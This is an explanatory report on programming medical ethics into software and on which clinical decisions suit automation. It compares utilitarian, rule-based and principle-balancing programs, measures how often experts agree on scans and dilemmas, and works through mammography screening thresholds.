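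Layers can be too strict, however. If length of life ranks above comfort, a treatment that adds one painful day beats one that spares the patient a month of pain. Decision-making capacity also still needs a cutoff. If the top layer counted partial refusals, even a very weak one would outweigh everything below it.

Some programmers have instead used weights to imitate a ranking. Nallur describes a robot that Vanderelst and Winfield programmed with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank preventing harm to humans above obeying orders, and obeying orders above the robot's own survival. The robot predicted the results of its plans and gave the largest penalty to those that broke the first law. This worked in experiments, but Nallur warns that a small coding error, even a single typo, could completely reverse the robot's priorities.

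### How much computing each framework needs

Stenseke asks how quickly the work grows as a moral problem gets larger, starting with the example of a salad bar. Rating 30 ingredients one at a time takes 30 steps, but sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and taste awful together. To be sure of the best salad, a customer has to rate every combination. There are just over a billion, and rating one per second would take 34 years.

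Treatments also interact, and their order can matter. The table shows how many possibilities a utilitarian program must check to guarantee that it finds the best one.

| Available actions | Best single action | Best combination | Best combination in the best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 billion billion |

A computer that checked a billion plans per second would need about 210 years for the last one, but only a fraction of a second for ten actions in any order. The transfusion case has just two options. Stenseke says that the growth may not matter when there are few options, so his result is no reason to avoid a utilitarian program for most bedside decisions.

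A shortage of evidence is much more likely to cause trouble. Stenseke's count assumes that the program can look up the value of any plan in a single step. But a doctor with four possible treatments would need to know how patients fare under each of 64 plans, and trials rarely compare more than a few, so the program has to estimate the rest.

Estimating probabilities can itself be very hard. Bayesian networks are diagrams that link causes to their likely effects, and no known method can calculate exact probabilities, or even approximate ones, for every large network in a reasonable time. Yet people have used these networks for medical diagnosis since the 1980s, because many real problems have a simpler structure than the hardest cases.

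The results matter more for decisions that continue over time. Stenseke imagines a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where an unwatched child may get up to mischief. A ward with a few nurses and many unstable patients is similar, because a patient's condition can change while nobody is looking. No efficient method is guaranteed to find the best way to divide attention in such problems, or even to come close, so a program would have to rely on rules of thumb, as hospitals do.

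Duty-based programs sometimes need less computation than utilitarian ones, but Stenseke thinks it is often false that they do so in general. In a study he cites by Lindner and colleagues, the time needed to judge a plan under a duty-based theory grew in proportion to the plan's length, while the utilitarian version was intractable. But a rule is quick to apply only after somebody has done the slow work of finding out when it holds, and the program still has to recognise the situation. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" means little more than avoiding collisions, but a robot in a classroom could cause harm in countless ways. Several kinds of formal logic for reasoning about obligations are also intractable, although researchers have built a fast one by limiting what it can express.

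The choice of framework also affects how many examples a learning program needs. Stenseke gives a standard formula for a number of cases that is enough:

cases = (1/e) × ln(H/d)

Here H is the number of rules the program considers, e is the error rate that people will accept, and d is the chance that the program picks a rule with a higher error rate than that. Suppose a form has 20 yes-or-no questions, and the hospital accepts a 10% error rate and a 5% chance of failure. If the program considers only checklists, in which each answer must be yes, must be no or doesn't matter, there are 3²⁰ possible rules and about 250 cases are enough. If it considers every possible way of sorting the answers into "treat" and "do not treat", the formula gives about 7.3 million cases.

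METHAD had 69 cases, so its designers had to restrict what it could learn. This is a good reason to choose a framework early, because a framework rules out most possible patterns in advance. The guarantee depends on reliable labels and on the right rule being among those the program can learn. If the right rule is not a checklist, more cases will not help a program that can learn only checklists. The formula also often overestimates how many examples a program needs in practice.

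Virtue ethics fits learning programs most naturally, since it holds that people become good through experience. *Moral exemplars for the virtuous machine* (Hindocha and Badea, 2021) discusses moral theories that could guide healthcare AI and the role clinicians should play. A program that imitated admirable doctors would need records of their decisions and someone to judge which doctors are admirable. It might also copy a doctor's decision to accept a patient's refusal without learning the patience she showed in first making sure the patient meant it.

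Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, where "perfect" means always finding the best answer, however large the problem. No doctor meets that standard either. Stenseke advises developers to aim for the best that limited time and knowledge allow.

### Scoring the agent, the deed and the consequence

The Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which Coin and Dubljević compared with METHAD, scores the person, the action and the result separately. In the version they are testing, each score runs from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive), and 0 means no information is available. The model predicts that people will approve if all three scores are positive and disapprove if all three are negative.

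The refused transfusion gives mixed scores. These are invented, and the agent is the doctor.

| Option | Agent | Deed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuse her against her will | +1, because the doctor wants to save her | −2 | +2 |
| Respect her refusal | +1, because the doctor means well | +2 | −2 |

If a programmer simply added the scores, both options would get +1. Weights would break the tie, but they would bring back the problems of the weighted score. Coin and Dubljević avoid this at first by proposing that AI decide only unambiguous cases, where all three scores agree. Their program would therefore leave the decision about the bleeding patient to a person.

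One test of the model is a scenario in which a robot searches a collapsed building and finds two survivors, one trapped by the leg and one unconscious. In one version, the robot amputates the trapped person's leg without consent and takes both people out. In another, it gets consent first and obeys an order to leave. In both versions the two survivors recover, but two others deeper inside could have been saved. Since the results are the same, people who judge the versions differently are probably responding to the robot's deed.

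In a third version, the robot gets consent for the amputation but ignores the order to leave, finds the other two and saves all four people. This version is less useful as a guide to programming, because the robot had no way of knowing that anyone else was there. People who hear the story know it ended well, but a program has to score the consequences before it acts. The agent score could also cause trouble in a hospital. Coin and Dubljević include in it the question of whether a particular person is more worthy of saving, but doctors are not supposed to treat patients according to their moral character.

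They also criticise METHAD for leaning towards treatment, because its cutoff of 0.5 leaves no neutral result for uncertain cases. That criticism is fair, and a programmer could fix this by sending outputs between, say, 0.4 and 0.6 to a committee. They add that METHAD counts consequences twice, under both beneficence and non-maleficence. This makes outcomes prominent, but it is weaker evidence of a bias towards treatment, because the harms under non-maleficence count against treating.

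### Letting the patient set the weights

The designers of all these programs choose the weights, rules or layers in advance. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued that programs which recommend treatments should instead respond to each patient's own values and goals. Her example of a program with a built-in value was Watson for Oncology, which favoured a longer life. She warned that if such value judgements are fixed and hidden, medicine could return to paternalism, with a computer deciding for patients as doctors once did. A program that asked patients what mattered to them, which she called value-flexible AI, could instead help doctors and patients decide together.

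Suppose a cancer patient can choose between chemotherapy, which would give her 20 months at a quality of life of 0.5, and comfort care, which would give her 12 months at 0.9. She sets a slider between 0% and 100% to show how much length of life matters to her, and quality gets the rest of the weight. The program divides each length by 20 months, so chemotherapy scores 1.0 for length and comfort care scores 0.6. Chemotherapy leads by 0.4 on length and trails by 0.4 on quality. The program recommends chemotherapy if she sets the slider above 50% and comfort care if she sets it below.

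However, the designer chose to divide by 20 months. If the program divided by 24 instead, the lengths would score 0.83 and 0.5, and the tipping point would move to about 55%. The same patient, with the slider at 52%, would get chemotherapy from one version and comfort care from the other. A program that lets patients choose the weights can therefore still contain hidden value judgements. It would be safer to describe the two futures to her in plain words and ask which she prefers, and to use the slider only when there are too many options to compare.

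METHAD is partly flexible in this sense, because patients can set a slider that trades length of life against quality of life, but they can't set how much their refusal counts. That restriction seems right for a capable patient, because her refusal already expresses her values, and asking her to weight it would treat a decision as a preference.

*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits a debate about this between McDougall and Ezio Di Nucci. One could reply to McDougall that a program which ranks treatments only gives advice, so the doctor and patient can still apply the patient's values afterwards. But they can only do this if they know what the ranking leaves out. A patient who sees chemotherapy at the top of a list may not realise that the list ignores quality of life.

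Value flexibility works best when a decision mainly affects one patient and she can say what she wants. It can't settle who gets the only free bed in intensive care, since each patient could choose the weights that put her first.

### Where each framework is workable

The table compares the three kinds of program on common clinical tasks. "Workable" means a hospital could obtain the inputs and most people would accept the form of the calculation, even if they disputed some of its numbers.

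| Clinical task | Adding up results (utilitarian) | Checking rules (duty-based) | Balancing factors (principlist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to a capable adult's refusal | Poor, because the answer depends on guesses about other people's reactions | Workable once someone has judged her capacity | Workable only if a separate rule protects the refusal |
| Responding to a confused patient's refusal | Limited, because her wish counts only if it affects someone's welfare | Limited to deciding whose view to ask for and in what order | Workable as advice if people accept the weights |
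| Choosing between treatments the patient would accept | Workable with her own ratings of length and quality of life | Little help, because the rules usually permit every option | Workable, though benefit and harm do most of the work |
| Giving one bed or organ to one of several patients | Workable once a public body has defined benefit | Workable for excluding unfair criteria or running a lottery | Poor without an agreed account of justice |
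| Deciding which medicines to fund | Workable with QALYs and an agreed price | Useful for setting limits, such as a ban on discrimination | Poor, because the principles set no common unit for comparing medicines |
| Checking for consent before an operation | Unnecessary | Workable | Unnecessary |

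## Whether scans have agreed answers and dilemmas do not

Researchers have measured how often doctors agree about scans and about ethical dilemmas, and the difference is smaller than people usually assume when they explain why hospitals automate the reading of scans but not moral advice. On difficult tissue slides, specialist pathologists agreed with one another about as often as doctors did on a set of ethical dilemmas.

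### How a scan gets its label

Training or testing a program on scans requires a reference standard, the best available answer to check the program against. The cheapest reference standard is an expert's opinion.

For example, doctors look for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, one eye specialist with more than fifteen years' experience set the reference standard by grading every photograph without seeing the program's answers. In *Cross-Camera External Validation for Artificial Intelligence Software in Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy*, three specialists each decided whether a patient needed a referral, and the majority's answer became the label. If two said yes and one said no, the label recorded only the yes, much as "Y" left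 out the two doctors who would have given X the intensive-care bed.

Readers also disagree about which photographs are too poor to grade. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, readers rejected between 3% and 27% of images as ungradable. Doctors typically refer patients whose images can't be graded, because about half of them have significant eye disease, so readers who reject more images send more people to the eye clinic. The readers also agreed little on how soon patients should go.

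Researchers can improve on a vote by asking the experts to discuss the cases they disagree about, a process called adjudication. They can also look for better evidence. A radiologist who reads a mammogram (a breast X-ray) sees only a suspicious shadow, but a biopsy lets a pathologist examine the cells. Most people with a normal scan never have a biopsy, so researchers wait to see whether those people develop cancer.

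Waiting for a later diagnosis does not always settle what the earlier scan showed. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Radiologists may have missed it at the screening, or it may have been invisible. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier scans for 46 such cancers. They judged that 8 cancers had been missed, 19 had left only slight signs, and 19 had not been visible at all. An AI program marked the right place on 16 of the scans and a wrong place on 11. A developer who labels all 46 scans "cancer" therefore asks the program to find tumours in some scans where experts see none, even when they know that a cancer followed.

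### How often pathologists agree

Researchers check mammogram software against biopsies, so it matters how reliably pathologists read them. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, compared 115 American pathologists with a panel of three experts. Each pathologist examined 60 cases, with one slide per case, and chose between four diagnoses:

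- benign, with no abnormal cells
- atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer but can raise the risk of it
- ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), meaning abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct
- invasive cancer

When the panel's three experts first read the slides independently, they all gave the same diagnosis in only 75% of cases, according to HealthDay's *Accuracy high for pathologists interpreting breast biopsy* (2015). They then agreed on a consensus diagnosis for each case.

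The other pathologists matched the panel in 5,194 of 6,900 readings, or 75.3%. They matched it 96% of the time for invasive cancer but just under half the time for atypia. They chose a less serious diagnosis for 35% of the atypia cases, as Jensen (2015) reports in *Diagnostic concordance in breast biopsies*, and called another 17% DCIS, according to the review *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*. These mistakes affect treatment because doctors usually offer surgery to a woman with DCIS, while a woman whose atypia is missed may get no extra monitoring.

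Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists re-read biopsies they had diagnosed six months before. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of the invasive cancers and 84% of the DCIS cases, but only 53% of the atypia cases.

The overall figure of 75.3% probably makes pathologists look worse than they are. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* notes that the researchers deliberately chose slides that were fairly hard to interpret, and EBSCO's *Atypical Hyperplasia on Breast Biopsy may be Misinterpreted by Experienced Pathologists* reports that 30% of the cases were atypia.

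### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages like these are hard to compare, because people who guess will sometimes agree. Suppose two readers each call 10 of 100 photographs abnormal. If they picked those 10 at random, both would say "abnormal" 1% of the time and both would say "normal" 81% of the time, so they would agree on 82 photographs without any skill. Agreement on 90 is then much less impressive than it sounds. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

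kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For these two readers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If they had each called half the photographs abnormal, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to more than two readers.

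In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine breast pathologists from the Netherlands, Britain and the United States graded DCIS in 425 women as low, intermediate or high. Their agreement, measured by a variant of kappa, was 0.50. It was 0.58 among the pathologists who used only the British guidelines, so shared guidelines helped a little.

Agreement was much lower in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*. Thirteen expert breast pathologists from the United Kingdom and Ireland judged whether atypia was present on ten difficult slides. They agreed 64.1% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.22.

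The experts then held two meetings to discuss the slides, but some dropped out before the end. Those who remained were unanimous on four slides, up from two. But another slide ended in a 5 to 4 split, and on one slide a 10 to 3 majority for atypia became a 6 to 3 majority against it. A program trained on that slide before the meetings would have learned the opposite of one trained on it afterwards.

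### A trial of mammogram software

Software can still help when its labels are imperfect. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which was, as far as its researchers knew, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

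In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to reveal only after examining the mammogram themselves. A radiologist always made the final decision whether to recall a woman for more tests.

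The researchers checked the results against pathology reports and the regional cancer registry. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later added the cancers doctors found between screenings.

| Result | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women included | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
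| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, with only seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out only to show that AI would not raise the rate by 20% or more, and they did. The 20% limit was a moral choice, because they had to decide in advance how many extra interval cancers would be too many.

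The program also depended on radiologists to overrule it. It flagged about 1% of mammograms as extra-high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall the women concerned unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women. Without their review, the program would have caused many more false alarms.

The trial used one program and one make of X-ray machine in one part of Sweden, where radiologists already recall few women. A much larger trial began in England in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says that the trial will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and test whether one specialist using AI can replace two for most images.

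### Fifty dilemmas

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built VALUEPRISM, a test of disagreement about values. Its 50 cases each have two options that a reasonable doctor could recommend. In one case, the doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. According to the researchers, holding the patient serves beneficence and non-maleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

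A language model drafted the cases from examples in the medical literature. Physicians then reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60. The researchers gave the remaining 50 cases to 25 physicians in the United States, who each chose an option without seeing anyone else's answers.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.244. The researchers had randomised the order of the options, so chance agreement should be close to 50%. At that level, this kappa means that two physicians picked at random would agree about 62% of the time. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes.

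The physicians were still less divided than the design might suggest, since the researchers had tried to include only cases where neither option was clearly better. The median spread of votes corresponds to a split of 18 to 7, and in about a quarter of the cases, at least 22 of the 25 physicians chose the same option.

Eight other physicians tagged each option in the cases as promoting, violating or not affecting each of the four principles. Pairs of physicians gave the same tag 59% of the time. This is awkward for programs such as the Barcelona recommender, which needs doctors to score every action on every principle. But most of the disagreements were mild. In 83% of them, one physician thought a principle was involved and the other did not. Direct contradictions, where one saw a principle promoted and the other saw it violated, made up only about 7% of all comparisons.

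### Machines that do not waver

Chandak and colleagues also put each case to twelve language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, ten times each. In 82% of the cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. Models were no less consistent on the cases that split the physicians. A patient who asked five doctors about one of these dilemmas would probably hear both answers, but she would usually hear only one if she asked the same model five times.

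The models did respond to the content of a case. Three models changed fewer than 9% of their answers on average when the researchers reworded the morally important sentences without changing their meaning, and 23% when the researchers reversed the meaning.

The models repeated their answers far more reliably than pathologists who re-read their own atypia slides, but this consistency doesn't make them better judges of dilemmas. When the researchers inferred priorities from choices, autonomy accounted for between 6% and 13% of the total weight for four of the twelve models, including GPT-5.2, compared with about 44% for the physicians as a group. Most of the other models fell within the range of individual physicians.

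Each physician answered only once, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement would last if they were asked again. Some of their votes may have been as changeable as people's choices between kidney patients.

### Comparing hard cases with hard cases

People often compare easy scans with hard dilemmas, which exaggerates the difference. The table puts several difficult tasks side by side.

| Task | Who answered | Agreement | Kappa |
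|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of four diagnoses for a breast biopsy | 115 pathologists, compared with an expert panel | 75.3% | Not given here |
| Grading DCIS as low, intermediate or high | Nine breast pathologists | Not given here | 0.50 |
| Deciding whether ten difficult slides show atypia | 13 expert breast pathologists | 64.1% | 0.22 |
| Choosing between two options in 50 dilemmas | 25 physicians | About 62% | 0.244 |

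The last two rows have almost the same kappa, so experts can disagree about a picture as much as doctors disagree about a dilemma. The pathologists' figure is imprecise because it comes from only ten slides, and kappa can change with the mix of cases, so the comparison does not show that atypia is exactly as contentious as medical ethics.

Both groups faced cases selected for difficulty, and selection has a large effect. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* describes a review of how often pathologists mistake benign tissue for DCIS. The rate was between 0% and 3.2% in studies that used consecutive, random or stratified samples, but as high as 34% in studies of cases that doctors had sent for a second opinion.

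VALUEPRISM must overstate how often doctors disagree about ethics in ordinary practice, because the physicians who screened its cases rejected some in which the patient's capacity to decide, or a surrogate's authority, already settled what to do. For this reason, they would probably have rejected the case of the bleeding patient who refuses a transfusion. Hospitals deal with many such cases, where doctors know what they should do even if they find it painful.

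### The ratio behind a threshold

Even if pathologists agreed about every slide and a program could perfectly estimate each woman's chance of cancer, someone would still have to decide how high that chance must be before the hospital recalls her.

Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold works here too, with the two possible mistakes in place of benefit and harm. Let F be the harm of a false alarm, which means recalling a woman who doesn't have cancer, and let M be the harm of a miss. If her probability of cancer is p, recalling her has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F and not recalling her has one of p × M, so the hospital should recall her when

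p > F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harms. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%.

In an invented example, 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. The program gives 100 women a 40% chance of cancer, and 40 of them have it. It gives another 100 an 8% chance, and 8 of them have it. The other 9,800 have a very low chance, and 12 of them have cancer. A threshold of 10% recalls only the first group, while a threshold of 5% also recalls the second. The last two columns give the total harm, measured in units of one false alarm.

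| Threshold | False alarms | Missed cancers | Total harm if a miss is 9 times as bad | Total harm if a miss is 19 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 20 | 60 + 180 = 240 | 60 + 380 = 440 |
| 5% | 152 | 12 | 152 + 108 = 260 | 152 + 228 = 380 |

Lowering the threshold finds 8 more cancers and causes 92 more false alarms, or 11.5 for each extra cancer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a cancer, and two radiologists could disagree about that even if they agreed on what all 10,000 mammograms show.

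Medical evidence can inform the ratio. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* notes that false alarms cause distress and that women who have had one are less likely to attend later screenings. If some of them then develop a cancer that screening would have caught, part of the harm of a miss belongs in F too. But no study can determine how many weeks of anxiety are as bad as a late diagnosis, and women differ about it.

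The formula also needs a probability, but Transpara's scores are closer to a ranking, because its makers designed it to place about a tenth of mammograms at each score. A score of 10 means a mammogram is among the most suspicious, and most of the women who got that score were not recalled. To apply a 10% threshold, a hospital would first have to count how many women with each score turn out to have cancer.

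### Correct labels for harmless disease

A biopsy can correctly show cancer in a woman whom the cancer would never have harmed, because some tumours grow so slowly that she would have died of something else without noticing them. Finding such a tumour is called overdiagnosis. It differs from a false alarm because the woman does have cancer, but she may then have surgery or radiotherapy that she did not need. Estimates of the share of cancers that are overdiagnosed range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

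Overdiagnosis changes the threshold. Let q be the share of detected cancers that would eventually have done harm, and let O be the harm of treating one that would not. M now applies only to the harmful ones. If every cancer that the hospital finds leads to treatment, the same reasoning gives

threshold = F / (F + q × M − (1 − q) × O)

Suppose missing a harmful cancer is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and unnecessary treatment is 4 times as bad. If 10% of detected cancers are harmless, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 8.1 − 0.4), or about 11%. If 50% are harmless, it is 1 / (1 + 4.5 − 2), or about 29%. Even people who agree on every value could therefore set thresholds that differ by more than a factor of two, depending on which published estimate they use.

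Doctors can rarely determine what an individual patient's tumour would have done if left alone. Once they have removed it, nobody can find out, so even a perfect biopsy can't supply the label the hospital most wants.

The same uncertainty affects the Swedish trial. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the interval cancer rates imply only about 11 fewer cancers between screenings. The others might have been found at the next screening, years later, or never. The trial's sensitivity figure can't distinguish between these possibilities. A harmless tumour counts as a success if screening finds it but not as a failure if screening misses it, so a program that found more harmless tumours would look more sensitive.

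Some of the evidence is reassuring. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Of the 21 extra cases of DCIS, none were low-grade, 9 were intermediate and 12 were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive. But pathologists agree only moderately about these grades, and the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Hernström and colleagues accept that only longer follow-up can show whether the women benefit.

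### Convenient labels

Developers often use an available label in place of the one that matters. The designers of the American health programs, for example, used the cost of care as a measure of need. Breast screening is meant to prevent deaths, but a trial would take many years to count deaths, so researchers count cancers instead.

Labels for retinopathy involve a similar substitution. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, "referable" meant moderate retinopathy or worse. The researchers left out macular disease, which affects the centre of the retina and can threaten sight, because their photographs could not show it reliably. They disclose this, but a clinic that reads only the accuracy figure might assume that a patient the program clears has no serious eye disease.

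The same photograph can get different labels under different official rules. According to *Diabetic retinopathy classification for supervised machine learning algorithms*, patients are referred under the international scale if they have more than tiny bulges in the blood vessels, while the NHS and Scottish scales require more serious signs, such as multiple haemorrhages. The scales also differ on fatty deposits near the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Patients are referred under the NHS scale if the deposits are within half the width of the optic disc, and under the other two if they are within a full width. A patient with deposits three-quarters of a width away would therefore be labelled "refer" in Scottish training data and might be labelled "do not refer" in English data.

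These technical-looking rules partly reflect how many unnecessary appointments a health service will accept to avoid one case of sight loss. A program trained on the labels learns that judgement along with the medical knowledge. If a clinic then sets its own threshold, it may unknowingly apply the same caution twice.

Developers also choose a standard for success. *Cross-Camera External Validation for Artificial Intelligence Software in Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy* required a sensitivity above 87% and a specificity above 85% for its program to qualify. A program that just met this standard would miss almost 13 of every 100 patients who needed a referral.

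### What makes scans easier

Scans are easier to automate for two reasons, even though experts sometimes disagree about them. First, evidence independent of the original reading can show that the reader was wrong. A radiologist who dismisses a shadow on a mammogram may learn a year later that the woman has a tumour there. When pathologists disagree about atypia, researchers can follow the women and see whose diagnoses better predicted cancer. This check is incomplete, especially for overdiagnosis, but a trial can still compare groups of women and show whether more survive in one than in another.

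The moral part of a dilemma has no such check. If doctors discharge the psychiatric patient and he harms himself, they learn that he was at greater risk than they thought, but not how much risk would have justified holding him.

The second reason is that the value choices in reading a scan are few enough to write down. Once people agree on a label, the main choice left is the ratio of M to F, with perhaps one more number for unnecessary treatment. A hospital could tell patients that it counts a missed cancer as 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and a patients' group could argue for 19. In practice, these numbers often go unstated. Hernström and colleagues published the scores at which a second radiologist read the mammogram, but gave no ratio of harms to justify them.

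In a dilemma, people have to agree on which values are involved before they can discuss the numbers. Chandak and colleagues tried to summarise each language model's choices with four weights, one for each principle. They then recalculated the weights from the same choices, but used the other physicians' tags for which principles were at stake. The principle with the largest weight stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full order of all four stayed the same for only 2.

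## Which clinical decisions are easiest to automate

Scan reading is easier to automate than ethical dilemmas because later evidence can reveal mistakes and because scan reading involves few value choices, which people can write down. Most clinical decisions fall between these two. Renewing a prescription or deciding which emergency patient to see first depends on both medical facts and values, so a hospital that wants to automate such decisions needs a way to tell which ones are suitable.

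### Six criteria

A clinical decision is easier to automate if:

1. someone can check the answer later
2. people agree on the goal
3. staff can measure the inputs
4. staff can correct errors before they do lasting harm, and people can compare the harms of different errors
5. the decision affects only one patient
6. the law, a guideline or the patient has already settled the value question

Some of these criteria are technical. Better instruments or more data can help staff check answers, measure inputs and correct errors in time. Others are moral, and patient data cannot supply the agreement they require on goals, the severity of different errors and the value question itself. Whether a decision affects other patients is a factual question, but it matters morally because a program that trades one patient's interests against another's needs a standard of fairness.

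A developer who can't check a program's answers can't find out which patients it fails. If an insulin pump gives too little insulin, a glucose sensor will show the mistake within hours, but no later measurement will reveal that a program wrongly decided a patient lacks decisional capacity.

A less accurate program is tolerable when its errors can be corrected later, which is possible in yearly eye screening but not when a program wrongly stops a patient's life support. If a screening program missed 12% of diseased eyes each year and its misses were independent, it would miss only about 1.4% of them two years in a row. It may well miss the same faint signs again, but the disease also tends to become more visible as it gets worse.

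Errors are also easier to manage when they cause the same kind of harm. Too much insulin and too little both damage the patient's health. But when a patient refuses a transfusion, wrongly overriding her violates her freedom, while wrongly accepting a refusal she did not understand leads to her death, and there is no common unit for comparing the two harms.

A settled value question is the most useful of the six because it can make up for failures on the others. People who disagree about whether an adult should be free to refuse life-saving blood can still agree that the law allows it. The American lung score compares patients and serves several conflicting goals, yet a computer can rank the waiting list because a public body has published the formula. But the answer may hold only in some places. Meier and colleagues note that METHAD would have to drop its question about the patient's age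 where the right to consent to certain treatments does not depend on being an adult.

Counting the criteria a decision meets is not a reliable way to judge how easy it is to automate, because one serious failure can outweigh five successes. Weighting the criteria would raise the same problem as choosing weights for moral principles.

### Eight decisions in order

The table ranks decisions from easiest to hardest to automate. Its entries are judgements about typical cases in a well-equipped hospital, and neighbouring rows could reasonably be swapped.

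| Decision | Can someone check the answer? | Do people agree on the goal? | Can staff measure the inputs? | Are errors correctable and comparable? | Does it affect only one patient? | Is the value question settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for diabetic retinopathy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Adjusting insulin from a glucose sensor | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
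| Renewing a stable patient's prescription | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting a chest X-ray as normal | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Ordering the queue in an emergency department | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No | Mostly |
| Assessing decisional capacity | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Ending treatment that doctors consider futile | Rarely | No | Partly | No | Mostly | Rarely |
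| Allocating the last intensive-care bed | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Rarely |

Repeat prescriptions are among the easiest decisions to automate because the doctor and patient have already chosen the medicine. A program only has to check whether anything has changed, such as a new pregnancy or a second medicine that reacts badly with the first. It can detect a change only if the patient mentions it or someone has recorded it.

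Moving one patient up an emergency department queue moves another down, but most people accept that the sickest should go first, and published triage scales define "sickest" by symptoms and vital signs. A program's triage decisions are still hard to check. If a patient sees a doctor at once and recovers, the program may have correctly identified an emergency, or the patient may never have been in danger.

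Assessing a patient's capacity to make decisions affects only that patient, but a mistake can take away her right to refuse treatment, which protects her from other mistakes. The rule that a capable patient's refusal must be respected is easy to follow, but it depends on the harder judgement of whether she has capacity. A hospital that automates both removes the step at which a person would have met the patient.

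The decision to stop treatment that doctors consider futile is hard to automate, partly because once treatment stops, no one can find out whether the patient would have survived with it. Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same severe brain injury. Doctors stop treating 90, who die, and continue treating 10, of whom 2 survive. A program trained on these records would predict a 98% death rate, although only 80% of those who received full treatment died. If doctors then used its prediction to stop treatment earlier, the next set of records would seem to confirm it. The death rate if all 100 had received full treatment might be above 80%, since doctors probably continued treating the patients with the best chances, but the records can't show how far above.

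People also disagree about what "futile" means. A treatment that gives someone two more weeks on a ventilator fails if the goal is to go home, but succeeds if the goal is to live until a grandchild is born. METHAD's recommendations matched the ethicists' judgments far more often on refusals of treatment than on futile treatment, which is consistent with refusals being easier to automate.

Deciding who gets the last intensive-care bed ranks at the bottom of the table, partly for political reasons. If a legislature adopted a clear rule, such as giving the bed to the patient with the best chance of short-term survival, a program could apply it even if people still disagreed about its fairness, and the decision would move up the table.

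### Software that decides without a clinician

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company IDx to sell IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye. Muoio reports in *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy* that the agency described it as the first authorised AI diagnostic system to give a screening decision without a clinician's interpretation.

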